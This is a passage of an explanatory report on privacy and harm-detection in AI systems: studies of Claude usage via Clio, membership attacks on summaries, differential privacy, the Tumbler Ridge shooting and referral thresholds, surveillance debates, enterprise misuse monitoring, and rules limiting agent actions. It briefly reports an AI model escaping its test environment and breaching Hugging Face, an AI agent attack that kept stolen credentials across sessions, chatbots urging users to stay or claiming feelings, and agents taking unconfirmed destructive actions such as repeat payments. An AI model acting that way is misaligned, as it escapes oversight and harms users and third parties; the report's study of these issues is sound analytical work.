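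The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial matters. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This does not show that Claude's warmth improved anyone's mood, since cheerful people may also get warmer replies.

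To measure how much time coding agents save, METR needed the missing potential outcome, which is how long each task would have taken without AI. METR had Claude estimate this from the transcript, then compared the estimate with how long the task took with different Claude models. Early results suggest that newer models save substantially more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This correlation is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a consistent error. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true times, but the apparent speedup would be double the real one.

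The groups received descriptions of categories and the number or share of conversations in each, but not the conversations themselves. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could check a category against the conversations in it. Anthropic's researchers often refine a question over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude users. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

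Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the system tends to exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will always find something. The cluster descriptions can then make minor problems sound serious, for example by calling a correct answer overconfident because Claude didn't hedge it. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and to use clusters only to understand what those categories contain. The disempowerment study similarly took its rates from a fixed scale that included "none".

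The agreements left the groups free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and details that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed categories covering less than 5% of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. The groups could ask their own questions, but Anthropic chose the three groups, ran the analyses for them on its own servers and left out business customers.

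### Can a summary expose someone?

Before sharing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they connected one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum cluster size in future studies.

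The specialists worked from the published results. Anthropic also considered an attacker who adds conversations to try to expose someone else's. It judged this possible, but said the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the added conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass several checks.

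Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this kind of attack on their own copy of Clio. They wrote 100 artificial but realistic medical conversations and mixed each with real ones from WildChat. The attacker tried to identify the disease in each artificial conversation and could decline to answer when unsure. Almost every answer it gave was correct. The table shows how often it succeeded.

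| Models used in the copy of Clio | Conversations analysed | What the attacker knew about the person | Diseases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | Age, gender and one symptom | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | Age, gender and one symptom | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | Age, gender and five symptoms | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | Age, gender and five symptoms | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | Age, gender and five symptoms | 2% |

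The widely quoted 65% figure therefore comes from models that Anthropic does not use. The attacker also knew which models the system used, the minimum cluster size and a list of 47 possible diseases. The target's conversation was always in the sample, but in a real study it usually wouldn't be, because Anthropic samples from a very large number of conversations.

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. After the August audit, Annamalai and colleagues replied that publishing results and admitting more researchers give attackers a motive and an opportunity, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. They also argue that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable in principle, but have not tested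 them.

The results of the audit and the attack are compatible. A randomly chosen Claude user probably faces little risk from the published summaries, but the risk may be greater for someone whose former partner or employer already knows a lot about them and wants to know more.

The paper's more troubling result is that the automated privacy check passed all 163 summaries it was given from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease. It gave the highest possible privacy score to more than half of them, often because the summary contained no names and the symptoms seemed generic. Tamkin and colleagues relied on the same kind of check when they found no private information in Clio's descriptions, so that finding is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In the August release, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every description themselves.

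Summaries can also leak private details without an attack. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, they revealed at least one planted detail in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then removed clusters of fewer than 25 conversations, along with any text that matched the patterns of the planted details, and found no leaks. This defence cut the number of published clusters by 41%. Mehta also knew what the planted details looked like, which a company looking for unexpected private information would not. Clio describes conversations instead of quoting them, which avoids the most direct kind of leak.

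Models also protect some people's names better than others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir, which resembles Albania. The models recognised 20% to 40% fewer of these than of common American names. In a test of Clio's method, such names were up to four times as likely to be left unprotected when the conversation contained text that looked like an instruction but wasn't meant as an attack, such as a user's request to leave a word unchanged.

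### What remains after removing identifiers

A company could avoid the limits of single transcripts by keeping each person's conversations together, but removing identifying details from them protects people less than it seems to, as Zaman and Garimella (2026) show in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated characteristics such as their age, gender or religion. They asked a model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

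The model's weighted F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. This score combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the evidence.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to take technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that they were American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People whose traits the model guesses correctly lose privacy, and decisions based on its wrong guesses may harm others.

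Wrong guesses about gender would also distort a study of harm. Suppose a fault affects 4% of women and 2% of men, and a company analyses equal numbers of each. If a model labels every man correctly but labels half of the women as men, the measured rate for men rises to about 2.7%, and the measured gap shrinks by a third. The company would do better to ask a sample of volunteers for their gender than to have a model guess everyone's.

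### A formal guarantee for summaries

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final summaries.

Urania first groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the clusters that appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's summary using only the most common keywords. This limits how much any one conversation can influence the summary, no matter how badly the models follow their instructions.

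Meeting the guarantee removes much of the detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations, then measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The ε values in the table are totals for all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
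| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

When ε was lowered from 17 to 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an ε of 5 is a weak privacy guarantee in the worst case, and it covers only one conversation at a time. A person with ten conversations in the data has an effective ε of 50, which provides no meaningful privacy protection.

Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared. Uncommon topics seem the most likely to have been lost, and a new harm may well begin as one. A problem that none of the 200 keywords describes will also not appear in a summary.

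AI graders nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to those of the simplified Clio 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept Urania's summaries focused. But both kinds scored poorly when a grader rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Urania held up better than Clio against the attack. All of the attacker's answers were correct against Clio. Against Urania, 15% to 51% were correct with an ε of 25, and 58% to 100% with an ε of 50, depending on the models used. Peter Kairouz of Google Research is an author of Urania, *CLIOPATRA* and the study of names, so these criticisms of Clio do not come from three independent groups. Anthropic could answer some of the criticisms by publishing a test against planted conversations.

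Urania probably loses too much detail at present for a company that wants to discover unexpected problems. Differential privacy works much better when the company already knows what to look for, because the company can add noise to a single count instead of a whole set of descriptions.

### Scoring the model's responses

A company can also study its model's behaviour instead of its users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) proposed this for psychological harm, which can build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances the company can't see. For example, the same affectionate reply might comfort one person and deepen another's isolation.

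Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft chose eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four of them, a model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the others, it urges users to stay for its own sake, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

They prompted several models to produce 47,062 responses, had AI models label them, and had a human annotator check some of the labels. They then built a detector in which a small classifier flags suspicious responses and a larger model makes the final decision. Averaged across the eight behaviours, 86% of its detections were correct, and it found 76% of the cases the human had identified.

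The detector flagged 1.5% of responses in a sample of ordinary conversations from WildChat, and 14.9% in a collection of conversations in which people had shown signs of delusion. In that second collection, after the model had shown one of the behaviours, it was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in its next response, depending on the behaviour. A single emotional remark may mean little, but a company could treat a long series of them as a warning that its model is behaving badly.

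The detector doesn't need the user's messages, but a model's reply often repeats what the user said, so some private information can remain. Context can also matter. When the larger model worked alone on conversations from Replika, a companion chatbot, it flagged 26.7% of responses for claiming to have a body. Many of the flagged responses contained role-play stage directions, such as a description of a hug, which the user may not have taken literally.

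Akpinar and colleagues warn that detecting these behaviours is not evidence of harm to any user, and they have not yet tested whether the behaviours predict harm. Such a test matters because, in the OpenAI and MIT studies described earlier, signs of emotion in conversations were a poor guide to the effects of voice.

The same approach would work for the budgeting assistant. Suppose a detector finds that the new version told 10,000 households to make a large card payment in the last week of the month, and the old version told 5,000. Because each household got a version at random, the company can attribute the extra 5,000 cases to the new version. It could change this behaviour without knowing who the households were.

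But the company still wouldn't know whether the advice had caused the 500 additional missed rent payments, because the detector's results would be the same whether or not it had. If the advice caused all of them, there was one extra missed payment for every ten extra households that received it. If a confusing rent reminder caused them instead, changing the advice wouldn't prevent any of them.

### After the conversation ends

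Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show how conversations lead to actions or effects in the world. Better models will interpret transcripts more accurately, but some harms don't appear in them. The 200 households that the faulty assistant misled received the same message as households whose rent had gone through. A model that read every conversation would find nothing wrong, but the bank's records would show that the payments were missing.

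Some of those families would return to the assistant when their landlords complained. A study limited to single transcripts would show a false confirmation that looked normal and, separately, a family upset about a late payment. To connect the two, the company would have to link each family's conversations over time. It would then have the kind of long record from which Zaman and Garimella's model could infer a person's country and gender.

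## When does preventing harm require identifying a person?

Suppose bank totals show that the new version of the budgeting assistant has told about 200 households that their rent went through when it didn't. The company can fix the fault without knowing who those households are, but the fix doesn't help a family whose rent is already overdue. Someone has to identify that family and tell them before the landlord acts. Totals don't identify individual households, and differentially private totals are designed to make identifying them even harder.

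Statistics about many people can often show whether a system does harm, but stopping one harm in progress usually requires singling someone out, and it matters who does that. The company could search its records for the 200 accounts and message each one, which takes an account number but not a name. It could instead ask all million households to check their rent, which would single out nobody but needlessly worry 999,800 families. Or a program on each family's phone could compare the assistant's confirmation with the bank record, so that only the family finds out.

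A private warning works here because the family wants its rent paid. If the person warned is the one planning the harm, someone else has to find out who that person is.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, where she also killed herself (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports 27 wounded. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

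OpenAI gave its account of that decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

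OpenAI had since changed its criteria. It could now refer someone who might pose an imminent risk even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. She wrote that the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago", so it probably started before the shooting. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it banned under the old criteria.

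The shooter got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. A company can ban an account knowing only its number, but it needs to know more about the user to recognize them when they return. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders. Keeping that promise may require OpenAI to hold more identifying information about the people it bans.

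Accounts differ on what the reviewers concluded. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that, according to the first lawsuits, a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. Thirty more complaints followed in September. Bond reports that these accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, of overruling the reviewers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the team's head was involved or that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already apologised for the failure to alert the police.

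British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations. The refusal may follow from OpenAI's policy on government requests, under which it discloses user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Without the conversations, the public can't judge whether they revealed a plan or only a fascination with violence.

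Even the full conversations would not show whether the old threshold was a mistake, because they come from a single account and readers already know that a massacre followed. Judging the threshold would also require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, what their owners went on to do, and how the police would have responded to a referral. The police might have prevented the attack, or they might have visited the house and found no grounds to act.

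### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and 1 in 100,000 of them is planning serious violence. That makes 12,000 dangerous users. A detector flags 99% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

dangerous users flagged = 12,000 × 0.99 = 11,880

harmless users flagged = 1,199,988,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

Only about 1% of the people it flags are dangerous, even though it is wrong about just one harmless user in a thousand. In general,

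share of flagged users who are dangerous = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of all users who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous users the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless users it flags. When π is tiny, f matters much more than s. Catching every dangerous user instead of 99% would find another 120 people and leave the share at about 1%. Cutting f to 0.01% would remove more than a million false alarms and raise the share to 9%.

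The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and people planning a mass shooting are surely much rarer. If 1 user in 10 million were dangerous, the same detector would find about 119 of the 120 dangerous users, but only about 1 in 10,000 flagged users would be dangerous.

People who intend no harm write about violence for many reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions people who ask about the news, express fear or anger, or discuss violence in fiction, history and politics. A detector has to distinguish a school shooting scene in a thriller from a real plan, though the two texts may look much the same.

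Companies therefore review cases in stages. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, a small team at OpenAI reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, and the company tells the police if the team finds an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

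Suppose the human reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. Specialists then examine everyone the reviewers confirmed, and they recognise 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones.

| Group | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12,000 | 1,199,988,000 | 0.001% |
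| Flagged by the detector | 11,880 | 1,200,000 | 1% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 10,692 | 12,000 | 47% |
| Confirmed by specialists | 9,623 | 600 | 94% |

If the company refers only the last group, about 94% of its referrals are correct. But by then it has missed 2,377 dangerous users, compared with 120 after the first stage, and its reviewers have read the conversations of 1.2 million harmless people. At ten minutes per case, one week's flags would occupy about 5,000 full-time reviewers.

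A second AI model could take over the reviewers' stage. If it made the same errors as the reviewers, people would read about 22,700 cases instead of 1.2 million. Strangers would see far fewer users' conversations, but software would still examine everyone's.

The table also assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic. The detector flags the thriller writer because the story resembles a plan, and a reviewer who reads the same story may make the same mistake. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless users instead of 1%, only 8% of the people they confirmed would be dangerous.

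A later stage helps most when it draws on different evidence, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. The police may be able to find this out, but a chatbot company usually can't. So the company may have to identify a harmless person to someone else before the evidence that would best clear them is available.

Loosening the criteria has a similar drawback. Suppose reviewers adopt a looser standard that recognises 95% of dangerous users instead of 90% but wrongly confirms 3% of harmless ones instead of 1%. They would find 594 more dangerous people but wrongly confirm 24,000 more harmless ones as dangerous, or about 40 for each additional dangerous person found. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what happens to those 40 people, because a further check by a specialist is very different from a visit from armed officers. BetaKit reports OpenAI's concern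 that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

### Choosing in advance who should know

When the danger is to the user, the user can decide beforehand who should be told. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept the role.

If automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they also think the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm has come up in a potentially concerning way, with advice on how to help. The message contains no chat details or transcripts.

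Agreement in advance makes false alarms easier to justify. A mistaken message leads to an awkward call from a friend instead of a visit from the police, so OpenAI can reasonably send one on weaker evidence than it would need for a police referral. But the friend still learns something sensitive, and a stranger at OpenAI has reviewed the case.

The feature can't help a user who has nobody to name as a contact, and users can remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis. It also does nothing about threats to others. Someone planning an attack has little reason to name a person who might stop it.

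### The case for telling the police

People in danger from a user may have no other protection. The students in Tumbler Ridge were third parties who had not agreed to the risk and could not complain about messages they had never seen. OpenAI's detector found the account eight months before the attack, so the company had a chance to warn someone.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies make this decision alone. Bond reports that he thinks only people who profit from the product look at the safety systems, and that the shooting showed the risk of relying on them instead of requiring them to report violent threats. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies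 accountable.

A duty to report could easily produce too many reports. If the law punishes a company for staying silent but not for reporting a harmless person, the company's safe choice is to report. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what a chatbot company could send them, including messages from people with mental health problems. He also warned that policies written in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one. If monitoring makes people guarded, as some studies of chilling effects suggest, a troubled user may never write the message that would have led to help.

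Supporters can answer that a duty could be limited to cases where a company's trained reviewers have already found a credible threat to real people, so the company would not have to read anything more. Whether this would have covered the June 2025 account depends on whose version of events is right. According to the September complaints, the reviewers had found such a threat, but O'Leary says OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning.

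### Marlinspike's proposal to watch the models

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, thinks the monitoring itself is the danger. He described to the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2026 how AI companies score what users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his charge that this machinery is larger and more efficient than any before it.

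The base rates support part of this charge. To find 12,000 dangerous people, the company in the example has to examine the conversations of 1.2 billion. Once it has a system that can do this, a government or a new owner could change the system to look for something other than violence, such as political dissent.

Marlinspike would monitor the models instead of their users. AI companies would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, then use them to check the general models. Cowen asked whether having AI watch AI really counts, and pointed to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marlinspike said it does count. The breach is a good reason to watch models, but it doesn't show that other models can monitor them reliably.

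This proposal fits the definition of impact. If a chatbot neither helped nor encouraged an attacker, the attack may not be part of its impact. A company can test how its model responds to violent plans by using artificial conversations, with no real users. Telling the police about a user is different because it may prevent a harm that the chatbot did nothing to cause.

But people threatened by a user want to be safe whether or not the model contributed to the danger. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI both of aiding the shooting and of failing to warn anyone about it. Better checks on the model might have prevented any help it gave, but they would not have produced a warning. If ChatGPT had responded perfectly to every message, a monitor for bad model behaviour would have flagged nothing.

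Monitoring the model can also miss misuse that someone splits into harmless-looking requests. If the monitor reads replies to real users, as the Microsoft detector does, some private details remain visible.

The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* shows that Marlinspike expects privacy to involve trade-offs. It refers to his view that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect, and to a tentative case for consent-based rather than centralised surveillance. Trusted Contact is close to the consent-based kind, although OpenAI still does the monitoring centrally.

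### Geist's case for transparency

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accepts in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies need to monitor users and sometimes contact the police, but he opposes a legal duty that would lower the threshold for contacting them. He points out that internet companies carry almost everything people write, so the same duty could spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. Harmless users could then face police investigations for what they write in private.

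Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and annual totals of their disclosures to governments and the police. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, since hindsight makes any decision not to report look wrong.

Geist told BetaKit that he saw no significant difference between monitoring chatbots and having Google monitor emails. But the two arguably do differ significantly, because an email service only carries a message, while a chatbot answers it and may make a user's plan more dangerous. This makes a chatbot company more responsible for its replies, but doesn't obviously give it more right to report what the user wrote.

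The total number of police referrals would also not show how many of the people referred were dangerous. In the staged example, the company makes 10,223 referrals, and the public could not tell from that total whether 9,623 of those people were dangerous or only 600. Publishing the number of cases at each stage and the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat would be more useful. Even then, the public usually wouldn't learn about dangerous users the company had missed until they hurt someone. Publishing very detailed standards might also teach people what to avoid writing.

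Still, publishing standards and totals requires no extra monitoring. It would let people debate the threshold before a tragedy, whereas Solomon had to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to learn how their threshold worked. Lawmakers considering a duty to report would need much the same information to choose a sensible threshold. But Marple's objection applies here too, because a company that publishes its own figures is still judging itself unless someone independent can check them.

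### A chatbot its provider can't read

Marlinspike also runs Confer, a chatbot designed so that only the user can read the conversations. heise's *Confer* explains that the user creates a passkey, protected by a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The user's device derives encryption keys from the passkey, stores them, and encrypts each message before sending it. The AI model needs the unencrypted text to produce an answer, so the server runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine and from its operators.

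Confer has published its source code, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* notes that people with the technical knowledge can check what code is running. Without that check, users would have to trust the operator to run the software it promised. They still have to trust the hardware to keep its contents isolated.

This design protects the thriller writer and the attacker equally. Confer can't find a planned shooting in a conversation, link suspicious conversations to each other, or give the police a transcript. It also can't study its own effects by sampling conversations the way Anthropic does. If its model gave families false rent confirmations, Confer would have to learn about it from its own tests or from complaints.

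The model can still read the messages within the conversation, so it can refuse to help with an attack or suggest a crisis line to someone in distress. An operator could also run a detector in the protected environment and have it warn only the user. That might help a family with an unpaid bill, but not the people a user intends to hurt. If the detector alerted anyone else, the service would no longer provide the privacy Confer promises.

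### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Anthropic has tried to keep the monitoring but change who holds the data. Some organisations had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic announced that from 9 June 2026 it would keep prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, even for these organisations. It already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes.

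The reason for the change was that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each interaction and immediately discards it may miss the misuse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next.

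Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept the 30-day rule. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes:

1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
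3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they alert the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate.

The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations. The monitoring is mandatory, and according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can examine. A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* identifies as Private Safety Processing.

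A bank's security team can often investigate an alert about the bank better than Anthropic can. The team knows which employee was working on what, so it can dismiss a false alarm without showing confidential records to an outsider. But this design sends the alert to the employer, and an employee may have more to fear from their employer than from a distant AI company.

It also depends on the customer's honesty. If the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations to find out. Misuse spread over a longer period than the rolling window could go unnoticed, and so could an attack split among several customers if the system analyses each customer's data separately.

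The customer in this arrangement is an organisation, not the people who talk to its products. If the budgeting company built its assistant on one of these models, the families' conversations would be stored in the company's cloud account, where its staff could read them but Anthropic's could not. The safeguards might detect someone using stolen credentials to get into families' accounts, but they probably would not detect a false rent confirmation, because it isn't a sign of misuse. The 200 families would still depend on the company to find them.

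## Can limits on actions replace knowledge of effects?

A company that limits what an agent can do needs to know less about the people the agent affects. For example, a budgeting assistant that can't move money can't pay the wrong bill, and the company can be sure of this without knowing anything about the family using it.

One such limit is to take reversible actions first. If a family asks the assistant to tidy up its records, the assistant can archive old bills instead of deleting them. It needs to know only whether the software can undo each action. The penalties for lost reachability described earlier, by contrast, require a model of every state the agent could reach.

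An agent can also ask permission before it touches someone else's property or data. It then has to know who the owner is, but not how much the owner would mind, because the owner decides whether to allow it. But a user's permission doesn't cover effects on other people, such as the user's landlord.

Limiting an assistant's access can protect both safety and privacy. An assistant with no access to a family's email can't send a harmful message or read the family's messages. The family loses some convenience, since the assistant can't contact the landlord when something goes wrong.

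Finally, an agent can pause when it doesn't know what an action has done. Suppose the assistant pays the rent and the bank's server doesn't respond. If the assistant tries again, it could pay the rent twice. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li that tested leading agents in similar situations, where the first attempt was still being processed or the request had arrived twice. The agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of cases. Pausing is also risky, because the first payment may not have gone through.

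### Why follow a rule if consequences matter?

Philosophers who judge actions by their consequences have long defended rules of this kind. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that sailors take an almanac with the positions of the stars already calculated, so they don't have to work them out at sea. In the same way, people can rely on moral rules that summarise what usually turns out well.

The argument is strongest when information is poor or hard to get. Suppose the assistant could advise families to make a large card payment in the last week of the month. The payment saves each family $20 in interest, but in 10% of cases it leads to a missed rent payment, which costs the household and the landlord a combined $250. When the assistant decides case by case, it wrongly withholds the advice from 10% of the families who would have benefited.

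| Policy | Average result per family |
|---|---|
| Always give the advice | −$5.00 |
| Never give the advice | $0 |
| Decide case by case, recognising 20% of families at risk | −$2.20 |
| Decide case by case, recognising 80% of families at risk | $11.60 |

A ban does better than the assistant's judgement if the assistant can rarely tell which families are at risk, and worse if it can usually tell. But to be that accurate, the assistant might have to read every family's pay records and messages. If families would each pay more than $11.60 to avoid such scrutiny, the ban is better even then.

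The ban still depends on knowledge of effects, because someone had to discover that the advice leads to missed rent in 10% of cases. But the company can learn that once, from a trial or a panel of volunteers.

The classic objection is that rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee. Aristotle observed that laws have to be general, but some cases don't fit any general statement. A ban on card payments at the end of the month would hurt a family whose card issuer will double their interest rate unless they pay by the 30th. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from recommending an equally large payment on a car loan. In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good.

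G. E. Moore had already offered a reply in 1903, arguing that people who think they have found an exception to a generally useful rule are probably wrong and should keep to the rule. His argument is more convincing for an agent that sees only a household's bank account than for one that knows the household well. It also doesn't help with harms that no rule covers. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) consider it practically impossible for designers to identify every side effect in advance, because people use agents in such varied settings.

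### Labels for what a tool changes

Software agents act through tools, such as a function that sends an email or looks up a balance. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. A rule can then refer to the label instead of listing every tool.

These labels are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a census of 98,291 tools in which labels were common but too coarse to show what a particular action would do. They propose four categories, which the table applies to the budgeting assistant.

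| Label | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from what it receives | Work out the interest on a debt | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at stored data without changing them | List this month's bills | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Raise the grocery budget | First read the record it will change |
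| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Email the landlord | Propose it and wait for the user to agree |

Sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the sender can't make the recipient unread it. The category of destructive actions therefore partly accounts for third parties without requiring any information about them.

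Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether small AI models could learn these rules. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks, and a program that replayed each run and checked it against the labels. Before training, the main model, Qwen3-4B, asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. It took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, while the first version they trained took none.

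They then gave the models 547 tasks in a simulated online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools. The table shows results for several versions of Qwen3-4B. All but the first had trained on the office tasks.

| Version | Office tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Standard training | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
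| Labels shown and some tools renamed | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Extra practice at declining when the tools offered don't fit | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
| Extra training on pairs of good and bad actions | 99.4% | 67.1% | 5 |

Standard training made the model better at shopping but less careful with money. Three other small models also took more unconfirmed actions in the shop after standard training. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first model had learned to ask before using particular tools, not before destructive actions in general. In the standard version, the model never saw the labels. When it was shown them, the number of unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, which could easily be chance. The most careful version completed far fewer tasks.

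Larger models may generalise better, but a company doesn't have to rely on what a model has learned. The software that runs the tools can block any action labelled destructive until the user agrees. This works with any model, provided the labels are right and the model has no other way to act.

Users can also miss mistakes in the actions they are asked to confirm. In a harder set of office tasks, the trained models never asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant. One version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. A user who saw only the first name might well have approved the invitation.

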